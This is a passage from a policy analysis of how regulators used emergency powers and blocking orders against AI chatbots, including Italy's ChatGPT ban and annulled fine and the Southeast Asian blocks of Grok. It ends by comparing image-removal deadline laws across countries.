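The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Unlike the powers in the DSA and competition law, this power does not expressly require the authority to show an urgent risk of serious damage. A chatbot cannot hold a conversation with an identifiable user without processing personal data, so the authority can in effect shut down the whole service by banning that processing.

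The Garante used the power as an interim measure. The order had no expiry date and would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

The Garante's four-member board normally makes its decisions, but internal rules let the president act alone in urgent cases, subject to the board's later approval. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the president, Pasquale Stanzione, adopted the order on 30 March, OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, the board met the company's managers by video on 5 April, and the board ratified the order on 8 April. OpenAI put its case six days after the order took effect and three days before the board ratified it.

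The GDPR's preamble says that authorities should respect a person's right to be heard before taking a measure against them. Within days of the order, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained in a mailing-list message, quoted by Benedetto (2023), that the president had acted alone and that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. The criticism is persuasive. If the board could meet OpenAI on 5 April, it could probably have done so a few days earlier. Although children were still at risk, they had been since November, and a short delay would have added little to four months of processing. The Commission later gave TikTok two days' notice, which suggests that the Italian authority could have given OpenAI short notice too.

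### What OpenAI changed to get the order lifted

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, using a separate GDPR power to order a company to comply with the law. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release about the decision, explained that if OpenAI did so, the matter would no longer be urgent and the authority would suspend its earlier order.

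Under these seven conditions, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to new Italian users before they registered and to existing ones when they returned. It had to let both users and non-users object to the use of their data. If ChatGPT produced false information about someone, OpenAI had to let that person have it corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. OpenAI also had to ask users their age, and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It could rely instead on consent or on *legitimate interest*, which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights.

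OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and ChatGPT became available again in Italy that day, 29 days after the order. OpenAI offered several of the changes across Europe, including a form that let users keep their conversations out of training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's changes did not match the Garante's conditions exactly. The Garante had asked for an age gate that excluded minors. OpenAI's version rejected anyone who gave an age below 13, but let people aged 13 to 17 in if they said that a parent had agreed. A child could get past it by lying. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct inaccurate information, and offered a way to request deletion. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and the Garante reserved the right to decide later whether that was valid. Accepting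 imperfect fixes allowed the service to return quickly but left the hardest legal questions for the full investigation.

The remaining conditions took longer. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. That day it told the Garante that it had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two newspapers. The Garante objected that it had agreed to none of this, and in June it said the company's further plans for newspapers and television fell below expectations. In September, OpenAI told the Garante that it would verify ages through an outside company, Yoti, which could check an identity document or estimate a user's age from a selfie. By then the service had been back for five months, and the Garante had lost much of its leverage from the block.

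### How the fine came to be annulled

In spring 2023 any EU data protection authority could act against OpenAI, because the company had no recognised establishment in the EU. When a company has one, the GDPR's *one-stop shop* rule applies, and the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases in cooperation with the others. This spares companies parallel investigations and conflicting orders, but it usually prevents the other authorities from imposing penalties themselves.

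OpenAI had set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already sent OpenAI its formal allegations on 26 January. It received a written defence in March and held a hearing in April. In its decision of 2 November 2024, it imposed the €15 million fine and ordered a six-month information campaign.

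OpenAI challenged the decision in court on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground, jurisdiction, and did not consider the other nine.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), notes that the GDPR does not expressly say what happens if a company acquires an EU establishment while a case is open. The court treated a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, as an authoritative but non-binding guide. According to the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante had not reached one by 15 February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland.

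The Garante had tried to avoid this problem by dividing the case. It sent Ireland the breaches it considered continuing and kept those it considered to have ended before February 2024. It relied on the opinion's statement that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also found the distinction impractical, because a judge would have to examine the facts of each breach before deciding which authority could investigate it, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case.

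The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach should apply to it. The court answered that the rules were the same but OpenAI's circumstances had changed, and that the EDPB's opinion covered that change. The judge added in support that other European authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the GDPR, and it mentioned the emergency order of March 2023 only as background. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that the Garante lacked jurisdiction when it issued that order, since no other authority was then leading the case. The court also accepted that the Garante had lawfully begun the penalty proceedings in January 2024. But OpenAI did not ask it to decide whether the emergency order was justified or whether the company should have been heard first, so those questions remain open.

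PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. There is no public confirmation that it did. The annulment is the last event in the case history in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

A faster investigation would have avoided the problem and preserved the penalty. The Garante had ten and a half months between the emergency order and Ireland's recognition of the new establishment. It received OpenAI's answers to its first questions on 19 May 2023 but did not send further questions until 6 October.

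### Whether anyone can still punish the earlier conduct

Legal commentators disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says that the case "merely changes hands" and that the Irish DPC will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that the DPC's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so it may not extend to conduct that ended before the establishment existed, in which case no authority could punish that conduct.

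The alleged failure to report the data breach is their best example. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to notify the authority, so the deadline passed on about 23 March 2023, a day before OpenAI created its Irish company. Ireland had no obvious connection with that failure at the time. But according to the EDPB's opinion, a transferred case *continues* before the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority had to drop everything that happened earlier. The court did not address this difficulty directly. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle it.

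The ruling could also affect how companies launch products. A company from outside the EU could release a product without an EU establishment and set one up if several authorities began to investigate. All open cases would then move to the country it had chosen. There is no proof that OpenAI planned this. It created its Irish company before the emergency order, and the court made no finding about its motives. A company that tried this would remain exposed to emergency orders from every national authority until the new establishment was recognised, which could be expensive for a popular service.

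### Urgent action when another country leads

Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority skip the usual cooperation procedure in exceptional circumstances, even when another country's authority leads. If it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can adopt provisional measures that apply only in its own country and last at most three months. It must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the Commission. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or a binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks.

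The Garante did not need the Article 66 exception in March 2023, and it could not have used it to defend the fine, because a fine for past conduct is not a provisional measure. The court mentioned Article 66 only to say that it did not apply.

The Article 66 exception would have mattered more for Grok. X already had its EU base in Ireland when Grok's image editor spread in January 2026, so Italy would have needed the exception to issue an order against X under the GDPR. A three-month order would have covered the whole surge, but the Garante would have had to act within days, and the order would have protected only people in Italy.

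In 2025, after complaints about deepfakes, the Garante had taken the milder step of warning people who use platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and the nudification tool Clothoff to imitate others' voices or images, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The warning may have deterred some users, but it did not require the companies to change anything.

### DeepSeek, Grok's training data and Meta in Brazil

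Data protection authorities have used urgent powers against other AI companies with varying results. Times in the table are measured from the day the company released the service or began using the data.

| Case | Start | First restraint | Days | Was the company heard first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 30 November 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 120 | No | OpenAI made changes and the service returned after 29 days |
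| DeepSeek in Italy | 10 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 20 | In writing only | The ban was still in force in March 2026 |
| X's use of posts to train Grok | 7 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 93 | Yes | X agreed to a permanent suspension in September 2024 |
| Meta's AI training policy in Brazil | 26 June 2024 | 2 July 2024 | 6 | No | The authority lifted its suspension on 30 August 2024 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its chatbot app on 10 January 2025 and, ten days later, the model that made it famous. On 28 January the Garante asked what personal data the company collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante considered this reply wholly inadequate and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. By asking questions first, the Garante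 gave DeepSeek a chance to respond that OpenAI never had, and this added only two days.

According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the order has effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company, which has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga point out that if DeepSeek set up an EU establishment shortly before an authority fined it, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and halt the other pending cases.

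The Irish case concerned X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which began more than a year and a half before the surge of sexualised images. X started using the posts on 7 May 2024 but didn't begin offering users an opt-out until July. In August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X using the posts. Unlike Ofcom's business disruption measures, the order would have bound X itself. The court didn't have to decide, because on 8 August X undertook to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. X made the undertaking permanent in September, and the case ended.

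In Ireland, the restraint came within days of the application, although the total of 93 days looks slow for an urgent procedure. The DPC had spent much of the time before the application talking to X while the company was already using the posts. The agreement covered only training data, so it did not limit the pictures that Grok could later make.

Brazil acted much faster against Meta, whose new privacy policy allowed it to train AI on people's public posts. The policy took effect on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the national data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part that covered AI training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. The authority was concerned that Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it hard to object and would use children's data. The ANPD rejected Meta's request to reconsider, and Meta temporarily withdrew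 some of its generative AI tools from Brazil.

The ANPD lifted the suspension after 59 days, once Meta had agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being. As in Italy, the authority acted first and then negotiated. The daily fine was tiny for a company of Meta's size, so it probably mattered less than the prospect of a long dispute in one of Meta's largest markets.

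Ireland's DPC had dealt with similar plans by Meta without an order. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its training on European adults' public posts before it had begun, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and measures to remove identifying details. Because Meta had announced its plans in advance, the DPC could obtain changes before anyone's posts went into a model. Early changes are especially valuable for training data because a company cannot easily remove it later.

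### Whether product changes matter more than a legal ruling

Europe's response to ChatGPT has produced few formal results. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations in 2023, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. Cross-Border Data Forum found in March 2026 that none of these authorities had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Only the Garante had done so, and the court had just annulled its decision.

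The same article argues that the emergency order nevertheless achieved a good deal, because OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI answered the Garante's conditions point by point in its letter of 28 April, and it had a clear reason to meet them because it wanted to return to Italy. Annulling the fine did not reverse any of these changes.

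OpenAI was already moving towards compliance, however, and some of the changes might have come later without an order. It created its Irish company six days before the emergency order. It had also drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's risks to personal data by 24 February 2023, nearly a month before the breach, although that was already three months after launch. The article therefore goes too far when it says that none of the changes, including OpenAI's European presence, would have happened voluntarily. The Garante's main contribution was probably to make the changes happen in April and decide what they had to include.

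OpenAI replaced one legal basis for training with another in 2023, but no European court has decided in this case whether the new one is valid. As a result, the next company to launch a chatbot can copy OpenAI's notices and forms without knowing whether they are enough, and an authority that wants to stop it must argue the same points again. The EDPB gave some guidance in December 2024 in an opinion on AI models and personal data, which the DPC had requested after its talks with Meta. But an opinion does not establish that a particular company broke the law, and it gives the people affected no remedy. Canadian regulators found in May 2026, three and a half years after the launch, that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

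Emergency orders also lead to product changes only if the company wants to keep its users in the country. OpenAI offered to meet the Garante four days after the order and was back in Italy within a month. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. More than a year later, the Garante had a ban on DeepSeek but had not obtained any of the improvements that OpenAI made.

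## Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines: blocking Grok first

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok over its sexualised images. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January, all without going to court. X had limited Grok's image tools to paying users on about 9 January, before any of the blocks. The blocks were also poorly targeted, because many people could still use the Grok account inside X, where the surge in these images had taken place.

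| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) | Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), through the telecoms regulator |
| Law cited | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020, Article 9 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Republic Acts 10175 and 9775 |
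| Known formal notices before the block | None | 3 and 8 January | None |
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Access restored | From 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |

Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) called Indonesia the first country to deny access to Grok. But Turkey had censored the chatbot in July 2025, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

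### How each government reached its decision

Malaysia gave X the most warning. MCMC sent its first notice on 3 January, two days before Ofcom contacted X, and demanded technical safeguards against content that could break Malaysian law. X replied on 7 January, MCMC sent a second notice the next day, and X replied again on 9 January. According to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), MCMC found that both replies relied mainly on user reports and did not address the risks in Grok's design. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, then instructed MCMC to impose the restriction, according to Bernama's *OBSCENE CONTENT* (2026). The process took eight days, about as long as the European Commission needed with TikTok Lite.

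Indonesia blocked Grok before asking X for an explanation. Its communications ministry, Komdigi, had already announced initial findings that Grok lacked adequate settings to stop people making pornography from real photographs, according to Literasi Hukum's *Komdigi temporarily suspends access to Grok on X*. On 10 January the minister, Meutya Hafid, announced the block, and the ministry summoned X to explain itself and propose technical fixes (ANTARA, 2026).

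The Indonesian rule is broad. Article 9 requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, *facilitate* or spread prohibited content. A tool that makes fake nudes in a private chat arguably facilitates such content, so the rule may avoid the gap in the UK's Online Safety Act. Indonesia's Constitutional Court has linked the 2020 regulation to a 2016 statute on cutting off access to illegal content, so the ministry's power did not rest on its own regulation alone.

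On 15 January, Philippine communications technology minister Henry Aguda announced a block on Grok, hours after X said it had stopped the tool from undressing real people in images. His department, the DICT, asked the telecoms regulator to block Grok within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026), and the regulator met that deadline. xAI had contacted Aguda to propose a solution, but the government went ahead with the block.

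The Philippines' legal basis was less clear than Indonesia's. Officials relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act, and *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (Delumen, 2026) reports that they also relied on a 2009 law against child pornography. The provisions they cited define crimes and set prison terms and fines. Officials also invoked the state's general duty to suppress illegal uses of technology, but it is not obvious that such a general duty lets an agency block a whole service without a judge's approval.

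In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) attributes the three governments' speed to their experience of blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales. The governments already had the legal tools and a working routine with internet providers, so they could apply both to a new kind of service without waiting for an AI law. Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation because other conservative countries saw similar harm and did not act.

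### How network blocking works

To block a foreign website, a government usually has to order the country's internet providers to stop their customers from reaching it. Aguda said the department had no button to press and every provider would have to carry out the block, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov’t moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*.

The easiest way for an internet provider to block a site is by its *domain name*, such as grok.com. Before a browser can open a site, it has to look up the name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that returns the numerical address of the site's server. The provider normally runs the directory its customers use, so it can return no address or a false one. In the Philippines, customers of the provider Globe who tried to open grok.com saw a warning that their connection was not private. BitPinas' *Philippines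 Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) traced the warning to a security certificate from a Globe address for forbidden sites. If Globe redirected visitors to its own server, they would see this kind of warning because the server's certificate would not be valid for grok.com.

A user can get around a domain block by choosing a different DNS server in the device's settings. A provider can instead block all traffic to the site's IP address, which is harder to avoid but can also cut off unrelated services at the same address. A VPN gets around both methods by sending the user's encrypted traffic to a server in another country, which then opens the site. The local provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

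Neither method can block Grok alone within X. A user's connection to X is encrypted, so a provider can see that someone is using X but not whether they are reading the news or asking Grok to edit a photograph. To stop Grok's replies there, the government would have to block all of X or persuade X to disable them.

### What people could still reach

In Indonesia the block was incomplete at first. At 7 a.m. on 12 January, two days after the announcement, a journalist from the newspaper Kompas opened Grok on its website and inside X, and it still answered questions. Only paying subscribers could freely make or edit images, but X had imposed that restriction itself. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, suggests that some providers had not yet applied the block and that some users had VPNs. Many people also complained that direct messages on X had stopped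 working, which may have been a side effect of the block.

Malaysia ordered providers to restrict Grok on both the web and mobile devices, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Some users in Malaysia and Indonesia could still reach Grok's account on X or the assistant built into X for subscribers. A joking reply from Grok's account called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight" and easy to bypass, Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes* reports. A chatbot's statements about its own availability are unreliable, but the reply shows that the account was still working on X.

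Renato Paraiso, who heads the Philippine cybercrime centre, told Bloomberg that people could still use Grok on X because the government can only block websites, which he called "the challenge for us" (Venzon, 2026, *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok, eyes X talks*). But BitPinas reported that some people who tried Grok in X's mobile app got a connection error, so the block may have reached part of the built-in service.

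The blocks therefore worked best against Grok's own website and app. This was useful because the website and app had weaker filters than the rest of Grok, and a block could keep out people without a VPN.

### Whether the blocks reduced the abuse

No one has published a count of the images that people in the three countries made before and during the blocks. The two main estimates of the surge cover only the period before the first block. On 13–14 January, when two blocks were in force, AI Forensics measured a sharp fall in the share of revealing images on X. But the blocks left much of Grok on X available, so X's own filtering is a better explanation for the fall.

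Malaysia's MCMC had recorded 17 complaints about Grok by 22 January, including eight social media posts that tagged it and one report it had filed itself, according to The Star's *MCMC receives 17 complaints on Grok, says Fahmi* (2026). So few complaints could mean that there was little abuse in Malaysia, but many victims may not have known about the pictures or thought of complaining to a telecoms regulator.

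The blocks are a plausible part of the reason for X's second restriction, on 14 January. By then Grok was blocked in two countries, including Indonesia, which had 25.2 million X accounts in early 2025 and was the network's third-largest market, according to Ashri. But Ofcom had also opened an investigation, and California was launching one, so it is hard to say how much the blocks mattered. They cannot have caused the first restriction, although MCMC's notice of 3 January could have contributed to it, along with pressure from India and Europe.

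The Philippine block came after both restrictions, so it could have affected only what xAI did next.

### The promises that ended the blocks

On 15 January, Fahmi said that X would have to show comprehensively that Grok could no longer produce harmful images or videos, according to Bernama's *Temporary Block On Grok To Be Lifted Only After Safety Fix* (2026). X's representatives met Fahmi on 21 January and then sent documents describing what the company had done. MCMC lifted the restriction two days later based on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", a lower standard than Fahmi had set, as Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports. MCMC had said on 13 January that it had appointed solicitors and would soon take X and xAI to court, but it restored access without waiting for a ruling.

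xAI made its broadest promise in the Philippines, where it pledged to disable image-manipulation features that people could use to make deepfakes and to exclude pornography from Grok entirely, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Paraiso said officials had checked the safeguards and were "satisfied", according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). However, one of the main fixes that regulators cited was the restriction X had already announced worldwide on 14 January. Aguda had also offered to let xAI use the Philippines as a reference in other countries if it protected Filipinos (Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*), which gave the government its own reason to declare the problem solved.

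Indonesia kept its block longest. X sent the ministry a letter describing stronger technical protections, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry began restoring access on 1 February on condition that it could verify these measures and block Grok again if X fell short, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The promises, as the ministry described them, had no numerical targets or deadlines, which would make a breach hard to identify.

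Researchers still found Grok producing sexualised edits of real people on X in February and March, after all three governments had restored access. The researchers did not sort the cases by country, so the findings don't prove that X broke its promise to any one government, but they do suggest that officials accepted the fixes too readily. TikTok faced a fine for any breach of its commitments to the European Commission, whereas the three governments relied mainly on the threat of another block to enforce X's promises.

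### The cost to users and the record of blocking powers

The blocks were much broader than the problem. A person in Manila who used Grok's website only to translate letters or check facts lost access along with the people making fake nudes. Most such users could have switched to another chatbot for a few weeks, so the harm to them was probably small. Trajano also warns that national bans can push users towards less regulated services. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads an Indonesian anti-disinformation group, supported the Grok block but told Kompas that the government should extend it to other nudification apps, citing research that identified 19.

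The more serious drawback is the discretion these powers give officials. In Indonesia, Hafid did not say exactly which Grok services the ministry was blocking or for how long, so neither users nor X could tell whether providers were applying the order correctly. In Malaysia, the minister who ordered the restriction also judged whether X had done enough to have it lifted. None of the three countries required independent approval before a block.

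Officials can misuse such a power, as they did in the Philippines. In June 2022, the same telecoms regulator ordered providers to block more than two dozen websites at the request of the national security adviser, who alleged that the sites had links to communist terrorists. One was Bulatlat, an independent news organisation. Its readers lost access for ten weeks, until a judge halted the block after protests and a legal challenge, according to Global Voices' *Red tagged independent media blocked in Philippine internet back online* (2022).

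The cybercrime centre that helped to block Grok also blocked the chat platform Discord in September 2026, because Discord had not given it the concrete commitments it wanted. The centre apologised to the users it cut off (Lamiel (2026), in *CICC blocks Discord, apologizes to affected users as agency awaits platform commitments*). The authorities later reversed that block too, but use of Proton VPN stayed high afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Proton VPN usage in the Philippines remains high despite the Discord ban*. Frequent blocking may therefore become less effective as more people learn how to get round it.

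### The case for acting immediately

The governments defend their actions on the grounds that the harm was immediate and a temporary block was easy to undo. Aguda said that people were using Grok to make child pornography and that the authorities had to act without delay. He added that the president had told officials to act first when the public was being harmed, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes*. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports that MCMC called its restriction a "preventive and proportionate measure" while legal processes continued.

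This is a good argument for acting before an investigation ends, since regulators can reverse a two-week block but not the spread of a fake nude. Action was still needed after X's announcement of 14 January. When AFP asked about it, Paraiso replied that "we cannot make decisions based on announcements" (AFP's *Philippines says plans to to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026)). The weaker filters on Grok's website and app suggest this caution was justified.

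But a temporary block can last as long as the officials in charge want. The block on Bulatlat was also reversible, yet it took a lawsuit to end it. None of the three governments announced an expiry date for its Grok block. A 30-day limit would not have shortened any of these blocks, but it would have forced officials to justify an extension if X had refused to negotiate.

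## Removal deadlines and bans written into law

A legislature can also require platforms in advance to remove intimate images by a fixed deadline, whether or not the platform is under investigation. The US, India, Australia and the UK have taken this approach to some degree, and the EU has banned AI nudification tools since 2 December 2026. A deadline works best for a single picture that the victim knows about. It would have done little about the surge of images on X, and the EU ban took effect eleven months after that surge.

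### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the law immediately made it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish an intimate image, including a deepfake, of someone without their consent. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, so they were not yet required to have one when Grok's images spread.

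The person depicted, or their representative, must first send the platform a request that identifies the image and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, along with any identical copies it knows of. No court or official has to look at the image first. The National Law Review explains that the duty covers websites and apps that mainly host users' content, as well as those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images.

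The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Its chairman wrote to various platforms before the deadline, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore removal requests or have no process for them. It later sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. There is no sign that it had fined or sued anyone under the Act by early December.

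In its letters, the FTC accused the 12 companies of having no removal process and told them to comply immediately. But a company could meet this part of the Act by adding a working request form and still go on making fake nudes. Like the UK's Online Safety Act, the US law mainly covers what people publish, so it largely excludes pictures that stay in a private chat.

The Act also defines intimate images narrowly. The definition covers images showing, for example, exposed genitals, female nipples or sexually explicit conduct, but not a picture of a woman in a bikini. Many of the pictures that CCDH counted as sexualised would therefore not qualify.

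Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) examined three forums where people make deepfake pornography and, according to Fontana and colleagues, found that new US regulation did not suppress the activity there. The study appeared three months before the platform duties began, so it could not test the 48-hour deadline.

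### India, Australia and the UK

The other three countries differ in who can start the clock and how long it runs.

| | US | India | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger removal | The person depicted or a representative | The same people, or a court or the government | The eSafety Commissioner, usually after a complaint | A user who reports the image |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 2 hours after a complaint, 3 hours after an order | 24 hours, unless the Commissioner allows longer | 48 hours, under a plan announced in February 2026 |
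| Maximum penalty for a platform | $53,088 per violation | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts | About A$825,000 at early 2026 rates | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| How to contest a removal | The Act provides no counter-notice | Appeal to a government-appointed committee or go to court | Ask the Commissioner or a tribunal for a review | Complain to the platform |

India's deadlines are the shortest. Until February 2026, platforms had 24 hours to act on a complaint about an intimate image and 36 hours to obey a court or government order. The deadline for these complaints is now two hours, which leaves staff little time to check them, so a large platform will probably remove the image first and check later, or use software to decide.

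India had already acted against X under the older rules. On 2 January its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about Grok's images, and told the company to review Grok's safeguards. This was a day before Malaysia's first notice and three days before Ofcom contacted X. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Even if only a twentieth of CCDH's 3.0 million sexualised images had an Indian connection, the blocked posts would equal about 2% of that twentieth. The demand to review the safeguards was potentially much more useful than the removals because it concerned the feature itself.

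In Australia, victims' complaints go through the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, who can send a removal notice to a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted the image. This extra step makes a false complaint less likely to succeed, but it delays the start of the 24 hours allowed for removal. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay a penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfake images of prominent women.

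Complaints gave the Commissioner little idea of the scale of the Grok surge. In January the Commissioner said reports about Grok had risen from almost none to "several" in the previous couple of weeks. Malaysia's regulator similarly received only 17 complaints. Regulators that wait for complaints can miss an emergency that is obvious from the platform's public posts.

In June 2025 the UK Parliament passed a law making it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until early February 2026, after the Grok images had spread. The offence can cover a picture made in a private chat, and the UK definition of an intimate image includes people shown only in their underwear. But it applies to the user rather than the company, and the police have to identify that user before they can act.

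In February the government announced a 48-hour removal limit for platforms, to be added through the crime bill then before Parliament. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It is too early to say how well those measures work.

### What happened when researchers reported images to X

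Before the Take It Down Act's platform duties began, copyright was often a US victim's best legal tool. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how it compared with X's own rules. They used AI to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that they did not resemble anyone real. They then posted each picture ten times from ten new accounts, making 50 posts in all.

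The researchers posed as the women and reported half the posts as copyright infringement and the other half as non-consensual nudity, using similar wording. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group over the following three weeks. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright but took no action against the other five.

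The test was small, and the two groups were not treated identically. Only X's nudity form asked for official identification, which a fictional woman does not have. The copyright reports needed a longer statement. The pictures had only about eight views each, so X might have responded faster to a nudity report about a popular post. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25 removals and none.

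Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the law. US copyright law requires platforms to act promptly on a valid notice, whereas X's nudity policy was only its own rule. But copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, because it usually belongs to whoever took the photograph. X also passes the name and address on the complaint to the person who posted the picture, which could endanger a woman being harassed by a former partner.

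The main change since the test is that a federal law now also backs reports of intimate images. Li summed up the result as "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). We would therefore expect X to do much better if someone repeated the test today, at least for pictures that clearly meet the legal definition.

### Why a deadline for each image falls behind

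Even a platform that met every deadline would have struggled with Grok. Suppose that a feature produces r abusive images a day, that someone reports each one d days after it appears, and that the platform removes it t days after the report. Once removals begin, the number online at any time is:

N = r × (d + t)

Grok produced about 273,000 sexualised images a day on average during the surge. If someone had reported each one immediately, a 48-hour deadline would have left about 546,000 online at a time, compared with about 23,000 under India's two-hour deadline. But victims first have to find the images. If that takes them a week, the totals rise to about 2.5 million and 1.9 million, so the shorter deadline reduces the number online by only about a fifth.

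This calculation overstates how much the deadline would help, because it assumes that someone reports every image and that the law covers all of them. If victims found and reported one in ten, about 2.7 million of the 3.0 million images would stay online however quickly the platform handled reports.

Private individuals probably have the hardest time finding the images. They made up nearly a quarter of the people targeted in Fontana and colleagues' sample. A celebrity may have staff who search for fakes, but a private person may hear about one only from a friend or colleague. Li told Hindi that under the Take It Down Act, survivors still have to find, document and report the images, then start again when the images reappear on another site. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), a study based on interviews with 13 survivors, found platforms' reporting processes hostile, opaque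 and ineffective.

The volume would also strain the platform. If checking a report takes one minute, 273,000 reports a day would need about 570 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Switching off the feature would cost much less. The US penalty applies to each violation, so missing the deadline for 1,000 requests could in theory cost $53 million, which could encourage a company to switch the feature off. But a company faces this pressure only after many victims have complained and the FTC has acted, so the penalty is unlikely to make it restrict a feature in the first week.

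### Matching known images

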